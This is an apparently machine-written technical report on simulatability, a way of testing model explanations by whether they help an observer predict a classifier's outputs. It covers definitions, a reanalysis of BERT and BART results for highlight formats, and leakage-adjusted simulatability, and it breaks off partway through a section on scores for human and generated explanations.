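# Simulatability: testing model explanations by whether they help predict the model's outputs

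## What simulatability measures

Simulatability is the degree to which an observer can predict what a machine-learning model will output. Researchers use it mainly to test explanations. A neural network computes its outputs through millions of parameters that no person can follow. Many methods now explain individual decisions after the fact, by marking a few words of the input as important or giving a sentence of justification. Such an explanation can look sensible and still carry no information about the model. To test it, researchers give it to an observer and check whether the observer predicts the model's outputs better with it than without it.

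The task model is the model whose outputs someone wants to explain and predict. The simulator is the observer, which can be either a human or a trained model in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Other papers call the simulator an agent, a student or a predictor.

Many of these experiments use task models that classify pairs of sentences. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known collection of such pairs, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000. The first sentence of a pair, the premise, is a photo caption. Crowd workers who saw the caption but not the photo wrote the second sentence, the hypothesis. A classifier has to output "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely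 false, and "neutral" if it might be true. The workers' instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the caption doesn't give the dogs' ages or their reason for running.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset for a related task, fact checking. Annotators turned Wikipedia sentences into 185,445 short claims, deliberately altering many of them, and in a separate step labelled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from Wikipedia. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA is supported, but verifying it requires combining a page that locates the riots in Los Angeles County with another that gives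 the county's rank. In the original task, a system must find this evidence itself. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) uses a version that supplies the evidence and renames the labels so that, as in SNLI, the model receives two pieces of text and classifies their relationship as entailment, neutral or contradiction.

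### The gain

Suppose a simulator goes through 100 sentence pairs and guesses, for each, which label the task model gave. Without explanations it matches the task model on 80 pairs. With explanations it matches on 86. The simulatability gain is 6 percentage points. In symbols, for inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with task-model outputs $\hat{y}_i$ and explanations $e_i$:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[S(x_i, e_i) = \hat{y}_i] \; - \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[S_0(x_i) = \hat{y}_i]$$

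Here $S$ is the simulator with explanations, $S_0$ is the simulator without them, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Hase and colleagues subtract the second term because a simulator can often guess the output from the input alone, and those correct guesses shouldn't count in the explanation's favor. The difference on any single input is 1, 0 or −1, so the 6 points are a net figure. For example, the explanations may have corrected nine predictions and made three correct ones wrong. Sun and colleagues compute the same difference using F1, which combines precision and recall, instead of accuracy.

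Studies differ in how they measure prediction without explanations. Sun and colleagues train two simulators, one on inputs with explanations and one on inputs alone, so the measured gain includes chance differences between the two training runs. Hase and colleagues train a single simulator, sometimes withholding the input and sometimes the explanation, and get the baseline by withholding the explanation at test time. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used human participants, who studied sample decisions of the task model and made predictions, then studied the same samples with explanations and predicted again.

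The formula compares the simulator's answer with the task model's output, not with the correct label, so when the task model errs, the simulator has to make the same error to score. Suppose the task model outputs "entailment" for the pair about the puppies and the stick. A simulator scores a point on this input if it answers "entailment" and nothing if it answers "neutral", the correct label. The explanation might help it predict "entailment" by marking "dogs", "puppies" and the repeated word "running", which would suggest that the task model relies on overlap between the two sentences.

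Copying the correct label can still look like good simulation. If the task model is right on 88 of the 100 pairs, a simulator that always gives the correct label matches it on those 88. That beats the 86 in the example above, even though this simulator uses no information about the task model. It fails on all twelve errors, and its gain is zero because explanations never change its answers. These proportions are realistic, since the task models of Sun and colleagues reach F1 scores of about 85 to 89 on their test sets. Hase and Bansal guarded against copying by using equal numbers of inputs the task model got right and inputs it got wrong. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, and point out that a simulator that always gives the correct label then has an expected score of 0.5.

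The subtraction alone does not deal with every form of this problem. A weak simulator might not know that dogs are animals. An explanation that links the two words will push it towards "entailment" for the first pair, which is the correct label and so usually the task model's output too. The gain goes up, though the simulator has learned something about English and perhaps nothing about this model. Only inputs that the task model gets wrong can distinguish these two kinds of learning.

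A prediction of the model's output can also be scored without deciding which label is correct. Correct labels rest on human judgement, and humans disagree. In the part of SNLI that Bowman and colleagues sent out for extra labels, all five annotators agreed on only 58% of the pairs. Thorne and colleagues wanted the claim "Shakira is Canadian" labelled as unsettled when the evidence merely describes her as a Colombian singer, because she could hold two citizenships. A simulator might reasonably expect a classifier to miss this subtlety and output "refuted", and that prediction is scored as correct if the classifier does so.

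### Two meanings of the word

In an older sense that is still in use, simulatability is a property of whole models. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. This requires the model itself to be simple enough and involves no separate explanation. Lipton argued that a linear model with very many inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, may be harder to work through than a compact neural network, even though linear models and decision trees have a reputation for being interpretable. He also noted that a decision tree may be enormous while the path from its root to any one answer stays short, so a person could follow single predictions without taking in the whole tree.

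Lipton put explanations produced after the fact in a separate category. They may give useful information, but they often do not show how the model works.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed testing explanations by having people predict a model's output. They objected that the field judged interpretability largely by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and they wanted to replace this with experimental measurements. Some of their proposed experiments take place in a real application, such as doctors making diagnoses, while others keep the human participants but simplify the task. In one simplified task, people choose the better of two explanations, which measures little more than first impressions. In another, participants receive an explanation and an input and must reproduce the model's output, "regardless of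 the true output". Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the result to depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether the explanation is the model itself or an account of a black box written afterwards. Hase and Bansal adopted these tasks and applied the older term "simulatable" to models whose behaviour a person can predict on new inputs.

Lipton's simulatability is a property of a model, and a person tests it by working through the model's calculations. In the newer sense, the person only has to predict the model's output, by any means, and a score based on the gain from explanations is a property of those explanations. A classifier with 110 million parameters fails Lipton's test, but good explanations of it could still produce a large gain. A simulator that has learned a single rule of thumb, such as "this classifier outputs entailment whenever the sentences share most of their words", may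 also predict very well without following any of the computation. Hase and Bansal value the test because they take successful prediction as a sign that a person understands why the model produces its outputs, but other researchers dispute that inference.

Both meanings are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a human can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. Poché and colleagues, also in 2026, use the word for how much explanations help a simulator predict a task model's outputs. The rest of this report uses the second meaning.

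### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the task model's output on a given input. For example, it receives "Two dogs are running through a field" and "There are animals outdoors", with or without an explanation, and predicts the label the task model will give. If the explanation is for that same output, it may reveal the label, a problem known as label leakage.

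In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees an input with the task model's output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. For example, it might see that the task model output "entailment" for a premise about dogs and a hypothesis about animals, and that the explanation linked "dogs" to "animals". It must then predict the output when the premise is changed to "Two children are running through a field". If the link mattered as much as the explanation suggests, the output should change.

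Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a harder task when they introduced the term. Participants would see an input, an output and an explanation, then say how the input must change for the model to give some other output. Hase and Bansal instead had people predict the model's outputs for inputs that had already been edited, because asking people to invent the edits does not scale well. Their version is also easier to score, since each answer either matches the task model's output or does not.

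### Kinds of explanation

A highlight explanation marks parts of the input as important. A method scores the importance of every candidate part, and the experimenter shows the parts with the highest scores. Sun and colleagues distinguish highlights by the size of these parts. A token highlight marks single words or pieces of words, such as "dogs". A token-pair highlight joins one token from each sentence, such as "dogs" and "animals". A span-pair highlight joins longer stretches, such as "running through a field" and "outdoors". Pairs are used because a label such as entailment describes a relation between two texts, and a list of single words does not record which word in one sentence bears on which word in the other.

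A free-text explanation, such as "Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors," is a justification in ordinary language that can use words that are not in the input. Poché and colleagues call these explanations rationales and note that a language model usually writes them.

Either kind of explanation can be convincing without being true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. Suppose a classifier has learned to output "entailment" whenever a hypothesis begins with "There are". For the pair about the dogs and the animals, a highlight on "There are" would be faithful, though most readers would find it odd. The sentence about dogs being animals would be plausible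 but would not explain this classifier's output correctly.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a less artificial case, in which a developer trains a text generator on human-written explanations and attaches it to a classifier. The generator will produce plausible text, because its training rewards that, but nothing ties the text to the classifier's computation. They consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the convincing but unfaithful explanation that comes with it for the model's reasoning. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Much of simulatability's appeal is that it asks people for predictions, which an experimenter can check against the model's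 actual outputs, instead of opinions about an explanation's quality. Whether a high gain is evidence of faithfulness is a separate, disputed question.

### BERT and BART

The task models in the comparison by Sun and colleagues are versions of BERT and BART, two pretrained language models that are small by today's standards. The researchers chose these models partly because some explanation methods need a lot of computation and others need direct access to the network's internals.

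Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each token, and lets every vector depend on the words to its left and to its right. Its training on unlabelled text, as *Transfer Fine-Tuning* (2019) describes it, consists of filling in words that have been masked and of deciding whether two sentences follow each other in a document. To make a classifier out of it, a developer adds one output layer and continues training on labelled examples. *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025) sets out the step for the version with 12 layers and 110 million parameters. A special marker at the start of the input receives a vector $C$ of its own, which serves as a summary of the whole text. The new layer multiplies $C$ by a matrix of weights $W$, and the softmax function turns the results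 into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$Z = \text{softmax}(CW^{T})$$

For SNLI, $Z$ holds three numbers, one for each label. This second round of training, called fine-tuning, adjusts the parameters of both BERT and the new layer.

BART has an encoder too, and adds a decoder, which produces text one token at a time. It is pretrained to restore corrupted text. For classification, according to *BART* (2019), the same input goes into both the encoder and the decoder, and a new linear layer takes the vector of the decoder's last token. BART's developers put this summarising token at the end, rather than at the start as in BERT, so that it can draw on the decoder's processing of the complete input. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BART with six encoder layers and six decoder layers.

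Their simulators have the same architecture as the task models, but learn from the task models' outputs instead of the correct labels. These classifiers have no separate input for an explanation. BERT takes a premise and a hypothesis as one sequence of tokens with a separator between them, so any explanation has to go into that sequence too.

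## Appending text or inserting symbols: how the format changes the score

In a study presented in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, Sun and colleagues tried two ways of writing a highlight into the simulator's input. With text insertion, they appended the highlighted words to the end of the unchanged sentence pair. With symbol insertion, they put angle brackets and rank marks around the highlighted words within the pair.

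Both formats point the simulator to the same words, but the scores differ. For BART, highlights raised the simulator's F1 by 4.5 points on average with symbols and by 2.7 with text. For BERT, text did slightly better than symbols. The experiment was meant to find which kind of highlight is most useful, and the format affected that result too.

### How the highlights are made

The study compares highlights of single tokens, token pairs and span pairs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the paper as a chapter, illustrates them with the FEVER claim about the Rodney King riots. A single-token highlight might mark "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A token-pair highlight might join "USA" in the claim to "California" in the evidence. A span-pair highlight might join "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles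 County". Sun favors the longer spans, arguing that isolated token pairs may not make much sense to a reader.

To score the importance of each part, Sun and colleagues used three techniques, known as attribution methods.

Shapley values come from game theory. To score a token, the method removes it from the input and measures how much the model's output changes, then repeats this with different subsets of the other tokens present. With $F$ for the set of all tokens, $S$ for a subset without token $x_i$, and $f(S)$ for the model's output when it receives only the tokens in $S$, the score is

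$$\phi(x_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{x_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{x_i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The fraction weights the subsets so that every order of adding the tokens counts equally. An input of 11 words has 1,024 such subsets for each word, and the number doubles with each additional word, so Sun and colleagues approximated the sum with Kernel SHAP. To score a pair of tokens, they computed each token's score using only the subsets that contain the other, then averaged the two.

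Attention scores take much less computation. Each layer of BERT or BART updates a token's vector by mixing in the vectors of other tokens, in proportions set by attention weights. Each layer has several units, called heads, that do this in parallel. Sun and colleagues used the most important head of the last layer. They scored a single token by the attention weight between it and the first token of the input, and a token pair by the average weight between the two tokens. Using the first token makes sense for BERT, whose classifier uses that token's vector, but less sense for BART, whose classifier uses the last token's vector. The paper describes no separate procedure for BART.

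The third method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral starting vector to the token's actual vector. The gradient measures how quickly the model's output changes as the token's vector changes. For token pairs, Sun and colleagues used a technique that applies the same idea to the attention links between tokens and combines the results from all layers.

Span pairs have no attribution method of their own, so Sun and colleagues built them from the token-pair scores. They treated the tokens as nodes in a network, weighted the links between the two texts by those scores, and ran the Louvain algorithm, which finds groups of nodes that are strongly linked to each other and weakly linked to the rest. Within each group, neighbouring tokens from the first text form one span and neighbouring tokens from the second text form the other. A span pair's importance is the average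 score of its token pairs.

So "integrated gradients" refers to one computation for single tokens and a rather different one for pairs and spans. When span pairs score higher than single tokens under that label, the cause may be the larger units or the change of method.

### One sentence pair in both formats

In this example, the SNLI premise is "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis is "There are animals outdoors". Suppose an attribution method picks "through a field" and "outdoors" as the most important span pair. If each word counts as one token, the pair has four tokens, so the other highlights also get four. The rankings below are invented. The vertical bar stands for the separator between the two sentences, and plain numbers mark the ranks.

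```
ORIGINAL INPUT
Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors.

Symbol insertion marks the highlighted parts of the input with angle brackets, each followed by a number. When the explanation consists of single tokens, each token gets its own number: `Two <dogs>1 are running through a <field>4. | There are <animals>2 <outdoors>3.` When it consists of token pairs, the two tokens in a pair share a number: `Two <dogs>1 are running through a <field>2. | There are <animals>1 <outdoors>2.` The two spans in a span pair also share a number, but a span can contain several words: `Two dogs are running <through a field>1. | There are animals <outdoors>1.`

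TEXT INSERTION
Single tokens:
Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. dogs; animals; outdoors; field
Token pairs:
Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. dogs, animals; field, outdoors
Span pair:
Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. through a field, outdoors
```

For symbol insertion, the experimenter puts angle brackets around each highlighted token or span in the input and adds a mark after it. For a single token, the mark gives the token's rank. Both members of a pair carry the same mark, which gives the pair's rank, so the simulator can in principle learn that "dogs" and "animals", for example, belong together.

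For text insertion, the experimenter writes the highlighted pieces after the hypothesis, from most to least important, so their order replaces the rank marks. Commas join the members of a pair, and semicolons separate one token or pair from the next. The highlight no longer shows where a word appears in its sentence, although the simulator can still find the word in the original text.

A word can belong to more than one pair. If "running" and "outdoors" were the next pair in the example, text insertion would add "outdoors" a second time. Symbol insertion would have to either give "outdoors" two marks or drop one, and the paper does not specify which.

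### Matching the number of tokens

A highlight with more words gives a simulator more information. A span pair may contain six or seven tokens, while a token pair contains two, so comparing the single best item of each type would favour span pairs from the start.

Sun and colleagues therefore let the span pair set the budget. For each input they took the top span pair, counted the different tokens in it, and then took as many top-ranked single tokens, or token pairs, as they needed to reach the same count. In symbols, with $T_E(x,k)$ for the set of tokens in the top $k$ items of type $E$ on input $x$, they chose $k_{\text{token}}$ and $k_{\text{pair}}$ so that

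$$|T_{\text{token}}(x, k_{\text{token}})| = |T_{\text{pair}}(x, k_{\text{pair}})| = |T_{\text{span}}(x, 1)|$$

An exact match is not always possible for token pairs, because adding one more pair can bring in two new tokens at once.

The rule equalises only the number of tokens. In the example, two of the span pair's four tokens are "through" and "a", while all four tokens in the single-token highlight are content words. This might put span pairs at a disadvantage, although their marks are simpler because each pair is always a single item with a single rank. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison accounts only for differences in token count, and they suggest studies with human participants to examine the effects of pairing and display.

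Matching the number of different tokens does not match the length of the input either. If every bracket, rank mark, comma and semicolon counts as one token, symbol insertion adds three tokens for each single highlighted word, or 12 in the example, while text insertion adds the four words and three semicolons, or seven tokens. For the span pair, symbols add six tokens however long the spans are, while text adds five here and more for longer spans. Sun and colleagues chose symbols for their main results because this format "avoids repeating the input text and increasing the input size substantially." Symbol insertion does add fewer tokens than text insertion for long spans, but it adds more for single tokens.

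### Training the simulators

Sun and colleagues used two task models and two datasets. For each of the four model and dataset pairs, they trained a separate simulator for each combination of highlight type, attribution method and format, and one baseline simulator on the plain inputs. This gave 72 scores with explanations and four without.

Each simulator shares its task model's architecture. It receives a highlight with each input, both during training and on the new inputs at test time. Sun and colleagues assume that highlights, unlike sentences, add no information to the input and so avoid label leakage, but this assumption needs to be examined separately.

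Producing the highlights takes a lot of computation, especially for Shapley values, so Sun and colleagues sampled only 4,000 inputs from each dataset's test set, split into training, development and test portions for the simulators. SNLI's own training set is more than a hundred times as large. Simulators trained on so few examples are likely to be weak, so some of the gain may come from learning the task itself.

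### The scores

Each cell shows the F1 score for BERT with symbols, then with text, and the higher score is in bold. The paper reports baseline simulator scores of 84.7 on SNLI and 80.0 on FEVER, though the gains printed beside the FEVER scores imply a baseline of 80.1.

| BERT | Highlight | Shapley | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Span pairs | **87.9** / 87.8 | 86.7 / **87.1** | **88.9** / 88.2 |
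| SNLI | Token pairs | **86.6** / 86.5 | 85.3 / **87.8** | 85.8 / **86.4** |
| SNLI | Single tokens | **87.4** / 87.0 | 85.7 / **86.3** | 86.0 / **88.4** |
| FEVER | Span pairs | 83.9 / **85.7** | **85.3** / 85.1 | 85.2 / **86.0** |
| FEVER | Token pairs | **82.7** / 81.9 | 84.0 / **85.6** | **84.4** / 84.3 |
| FEVER | Single tokens | 84.0 / **85.8** | 82.3 / **84.5** | 81.8 / **82.0** |

For BART, the baselines are 79.9 on SNLI and 73.4 on FEVER.

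| BART | Highlight | Shapley | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Span pairs | **87.8** / 86.8 | **87.3** / 85.0 | **86.5** / 84.3 |
| SNLI | Token pairs | **83.5** / 81.2 | **84.2** / 82.6 | **84.6** / 81.6 |
| SNLI | Single tokens | **88.2** / 83.3 | 81.4 / **83.8** | **85.8** / 82.2 |
| FEVER | Span pairs | **80.6** / 78.2 | **76.1** / 75.3 | **75.2** / 74.6 |
| FEVER | Token pairs | **78.9** / 74.8 | **75.9** / 74.1 | **74.7** / 73.9 |
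| FEVER | Single tokens | **80.1** / 77.6 | **75.0** / 74.9 | **74.1** / 73.6 |

All 72 scores are above their baselines. The smallest gain is a few tenths of a point, for BART on FEVER when single tokens from integrated gradients are appended as text. The largest is 8.3 points, for BART on SNLI when single tokens from Shapley values are marked with symbols. Appending those same tokens as text gives a gain of only 3.4 points.

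Sun and colleagues write that text insertion "consistently outperforms" symbol insertion for BERT and that the opposite holds for BART. A count from their tables supports the BART claim much better than the BERT claim. For BART, symbols are ahead in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. The one exception is the single tokens chosen by attention on SNLI, where text leads by 2.4 points. For BERT, text is ahead in 11 of 18 comparisons, by 0.7 points on average, and in only 5 of 9 on SNLI.

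If the two formats were equally good and chance decided each comparison, a given format would win 11 or more out of 18 about a quarter of the time, and 17 or more about once in 14,000 times. This calculation is rough because the 18 comparisons are not independent: they use the same test inputs and overlapping highlights. It also leaves out the size of the differences, which somewhat favours text for BERT. Text never loses by more than 0.8 points, and it wins by 1.6 or more in six comparisons, which account for nearly the whole average lead. Four of those six involve highlights from attention or single tokens on FEVER, a pattern too scattered to support much of a conclusion. Text seems to have a slight advantage for BERT on average, but the reverse could easily be true for a particular kind of highlight.

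### The format changes which explanation wins

The average gains over the baseline in these tables show that the bonus for one format differs between explanations, so the choice of format can change how they rank. A constant bonus would be harmless because it would raise every explanation's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

| Average gain in F1 points | BERT, symbols | BERT, text | BART, symbols | BART, text |
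|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span pairs | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Token pairs | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Single tokens | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Comparisons in which span pairs come first | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Each comparison in the bottom row is between the three highlight types, with the model, dataset, attribution method and format held fixed. For BERT, span pairs score highest in five of six comparisons with symbols and two of six with text. Their average gain is slightly higher with text, but the other two types improve more and overtake them in several comparisons. In the four text comparisons that span pairs lose, they trail by only 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 points.

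Sun and colleagues' main finding on simulatability is that span pairs are the most useful highlight in 9 of 12 cases, which they attribute to the context and coherence that a span provides. These 12 cases cover only the symbol format, and the printed scores appear to give 10 rather than 9. In the text format, the count is 8 of 12. The study's preprint, *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024), has the same scores and also reports nine, so the discrepancy is not a late printing error.

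On average, span pairs do best for both models in both formats, though the BERT results with text provide much weaker evidence for this on their own. In those results, single tokens also do better than token pairs, whereas token pairs do better when BERT is tested with symbols.

The format also changes how the attribution methods rank. For single tokens on SNLI with BART, attention is the worst of the three methods with inserted symbols, scoring 81.4 against 88.2 for Shapley values, but the best with appended text. Attention also moves from last with symbols to first with text for token pairs on SNLI with BERT. The best attribution method differs between the formats in six of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and highlight type.

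Neither format's results support Sun and colleagues' statement that integrated gradients consistently perform best for span pairs. For BERT, integrated gradients rank first on both datasets when text is appended, but only on SNLI when symbols are inserted. For BART, they rank last in every case.

Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep the format the same when they compare explanation types. That is sensible, since otherwise a difference between formats could be mistaken for a difference between explanations. But even then, the choice of format can determine which explanation type scores best, so it would be safer to test both appended text and inserted symbols and report a ranking only where they agree. A one-point lead for a new attribution method in a single format is weak evidence that it is better than an old one, because a change of punctuation can move the score by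 two or three points.

### How large is the noise?

Whether a half-point difference means anything depends partly on how many inputs the simulators were tested on, which Sun and colleagues do not report. The test inputs are part of a sample of at most 4,000. The sample may be smaller, because they say they reused the inputs that have human annotations, which number 3,865 for SNLI and 3,206 for FEVER.

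A rough estimate is still possible. When two simulators answer the same $n$ inputs, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores comes from the inputs on which only one of them is right. If $d$ is the share of such inputs and the difference in scores is small, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

This formula is for accuracy, but it should be a fair guide to F1 here. If $d$ is 10%, which is a guess, a test portion of 800 inputs gives a standard error of 1.1 points, so a difference would need to exceed about 2.2 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. With 400 inputs, the threshold is about 3.1 points. It would still be about 1 point if all 3,865 SNLI inputs had gone into the test portion, leaving none for training.

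Almost none of the individual differences between formats exceed the 2.2-point threshold for BERT, while about half do for BART. In the BERT text results, span pairs lose to other highlights by less than even the impossibly low threshold of 1 point. Their fall from five wins to two is therefore better evidence that the ranking is unstable than that the text format is bad for span pairs.

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so scores also vary by chance between training runs. The tables give one score per condition and don't show the spread over repeated runs. This matters most for the baselines, because all 18 gains for a given model and dataset use the same baseline score. If the baseline simulator happened to train badly, all 18 would be too high. Comparisons between formats avoid this particular problem because the baseline is the same on both sides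 and cancels out.

### What the design cannot separate

The experiment cannot show why BERT and BART gave opposite results, because the simulator and the task model change architecture together. When BART replaces BERT, it replaces both the model that reads the highlights and the model that they come from. BART may be better at reading brackets in the middle of a sentence. But its highlights could also, for example, consist of words whose position matters more, which would favour symbols whichever model read them.

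Swapping the simulators would show whether symbols work better with BART because of how the simulator processes its input or because of the highlights. A BERT simulator would learn to predict the BART task model from BART's highlights, and a BART simulator would do the same for BERT. If symbols still work better for the BART simulator, the cause is how it processes the input, whereas if they now work better for the BERT simulator, the cause is BART's highlights. The highlights already exist, so the extra work is mainly training more small classifiers.

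The simulatability tables also lack a control with random highlights. Sun and colleagues include a random baseline in their tests of faithfulness, agreement with human annotations and complexity, but here they compare only with a simulator that receives no inserted material. The reported gain therefore combines the effect of the highlight's information with any effect of the insertion itself. Brackets around arbitrary words might make prediction worse, in which case the gain understates how much the highlights' information helps. Repeating a few words of the input might conceivably help even when the choice of words doesn't depend on the task model.

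With a random control in each format, a researcher could subtract the score for random highlights from the score for real ones. If BART scored 1.8 points lower with random highlights in text format than in symbol format, the difference between the formats would come entirely from how the highlights were inserted, and the real highlights would be equally informative in both. A second control could highlight words that occur in both sentences, which requires no access to the task model. If these highlights helped the simulator as much as those from an attribution method, the simulator would not need the attribution.

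Sun states that the thesis reprints the paper verbatim apart from light reformatting. The thesis's summary of the study contains no further simulatability results.

### Possible causes

No direct evidence supports any of the following explanations, though the tables are relevant to some of them. Each explanation could be tested with an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component to see whether the effect disappears.

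Input length does not seem to explain why BART does worse with appended text than with symbols. Both formats lengthen the input, and a longer input may be harder for a simulator with little training data. If length were the cause, the gap should be largest for span pairs, where appending text adds the most words compared with inserting symbols. But symbols lead by about 1.5 points for span pairs, the same as for single tokens, and by 2.3 for token pairs. A direct test would be to pad the shorter version with neutral filler until both had equal length, then train the simulators again.

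Text insertion makes highlighted words appear twice, and words in several token pairs appear even more often. BART gets its lowest average gain, 1.4 points, from token pairs written as text, as expected if repetition hurt its performance. BERT doesn't show this weakness and gains 3.0 points from the same highlights. An experimenter could test this explanation by writing each word only once, however many pairs it belongs to, and checking whether BART's gain increases.

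The position of the repeated words may also matter. They come right after the hypothesis, so a simulator may treat them as part of it. Given "There are animals outdoors. dogs; animals; outdoors; field", a simulator that relies on word overlap might predict entailment because "dogs" and "field" also appear in the premise. This could be tested by adding a second separator before the appended words, or by checking whether simulators wrongly predict "entailment" more often with text insertion than with symbols.

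Symbols may lower the score because they separate words that were next to each other. Brackets around a span keep its words together, but symbols around a single token cut it off from its neighbours. If this separation does harm, the disadvantage of symbols should be largest for single tokens and smallest for span pairs. BERT's results follow that order, with appended text scoring higher than symbols by 1.1 points for single tokens, 0.6 for token pairs and 0.3 for span pairs. However, the differences are small, and symbols also add more tokens in the single-token case, so an effect of length would produce the same order. BART's results don't show the pattern.

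An experimenter could separate the two by marking words without inserting anything. BERT and BART turn each token into a vector before the first layer, and adding a learned "highlighted" vector to those of the chosen tokens would mark them without changing the word order or length. If BERT simulators scored higher with this method than with brackets, that would show that inserting the brackets had lowered their scores.

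BART was pretrained to restore corrupted text, which may have made it less sensitive to stray symbols. That might explain why symbols don't hurt its performance, but not why appended text helps it so much less. Testing this idea would require comparing simulators that have the same architecture and differ only in their pretraining. This would take more compute than the other experiments because the simulators would have to be pretrained.

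Text insertion works poorly for BART, even though BART's classifier reads from the end of the input, directly after the appended words. A list of loose words just before the final token may disturb the summary that BART forms there. Putting the list before the premise would test whether its position is the problem, without changing either model.

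## When the explanation gives away the answer

A simulator can score well without learning anything about the task model if the explanation contains the output. Suppose the explanation for "Two dogs are running through a field" and "The pets are sitting on a couch" ends with "so the sentences contradict each other". A simulator that reads only this ending will correctly predict "contradiction", whatever led the task model to that output. This problem, called label leakage, raises the score with explanations but not the score without them, so the whole increase counts towards the simulatability gain.

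Explanations often give away the answer less directly. In e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations written by people, the wording of the explanations tends to vary with the label. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) note in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that "A is a B" usually goes with entailment and "A is not a B" with contradiction. One annotator explained a neutral label by writing "You can not infer they are at church." A simulator trained on thousands of such sentences can learn that "can not infer" means neutral and ignore the rest of the explanation.

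An explanation can leak the label and still be good. Explaining why two sentences contradict each other, for example, usually makes it clear that they do. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak the label, as do about 85% of those in CoS-E, a set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA, whose multiple-choice questions test everyday knowledge. Leakage is a problem for measurement because the gain doesn't distinguish a simulator that used an explanation's content from one that copied its conclusion.

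### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to separate the two. Their simulator is T5-Base, a pretrained text-to-text language model with 220 million parameters. They randomly drop the whole input or the whole explanation from some training examples so that the simulator can predict each test example's output from both, from the input alone, or from the explanation alone. Simulators trained without this dropping relied too heavily on explanations and did worse on inputs alone than a model trained only on inputs, which would have made the gain from explanations look too large.

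The third prediction serves as the test for leakage. If the simulator predicts the output correctly from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. With $S(x_i, e_i)$, $S(x_i)$ and $S(e_i)$ for the three predictions, the leakage indicator is

$$k_i = \mathbb{1}[S(e_i) = \hat{y}_i]$$

Hase and colleagues split the examples into a leaking group ($k=1$) and a non-leaking group ($k=0$), compute the gain within each, and average the two gains without regard to the groups' sizes $n_1$ and $n_0$:

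$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big(\mathbb{1}[S(x_i,e_i)=\hat{y}_i]-\mathbb{1}[S(x_i)=\hat{y}_i]\big), \qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1)$$

They chose the unweighted average so that the larger group, usually the leaking one, would not dominate the score.

Here is an invented example with 100 explanations, of which 80 leak:

| | Leaking (80) | Non-leaking (20) | All (100) |
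|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without explanations | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Correct with explanations | 78 | 9 | 87 |
| Change in percentage points | +10 | −15 | +5 |

The raw gain is 5 points, but LAS is (10 − 15)/2 = −2.5. The explanations helped only when the simulator could read off the answer, and made its predictions less accurate otherwise. LAS is also sensitive to the small group, because each non-leaking explanation has four times the weight of a leaking one. With two more correct predictions among the 20, that group's change would be −5 instead of −15, and LAS would be +2.5.

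### Scores for human and generated explanations

Hase and colleagues scored explanations written by humans and by four generators built from T5. In two designs, one model learns both to answer and to explain, while in the other two, a separate generator writes explanations, which a classifier receives along with the input. The "reasoning" versions give the generator only the input. The "rationalizing" versions also give it an answer to justify, and if the generator is separate, it writes one explanation for each possible answer.

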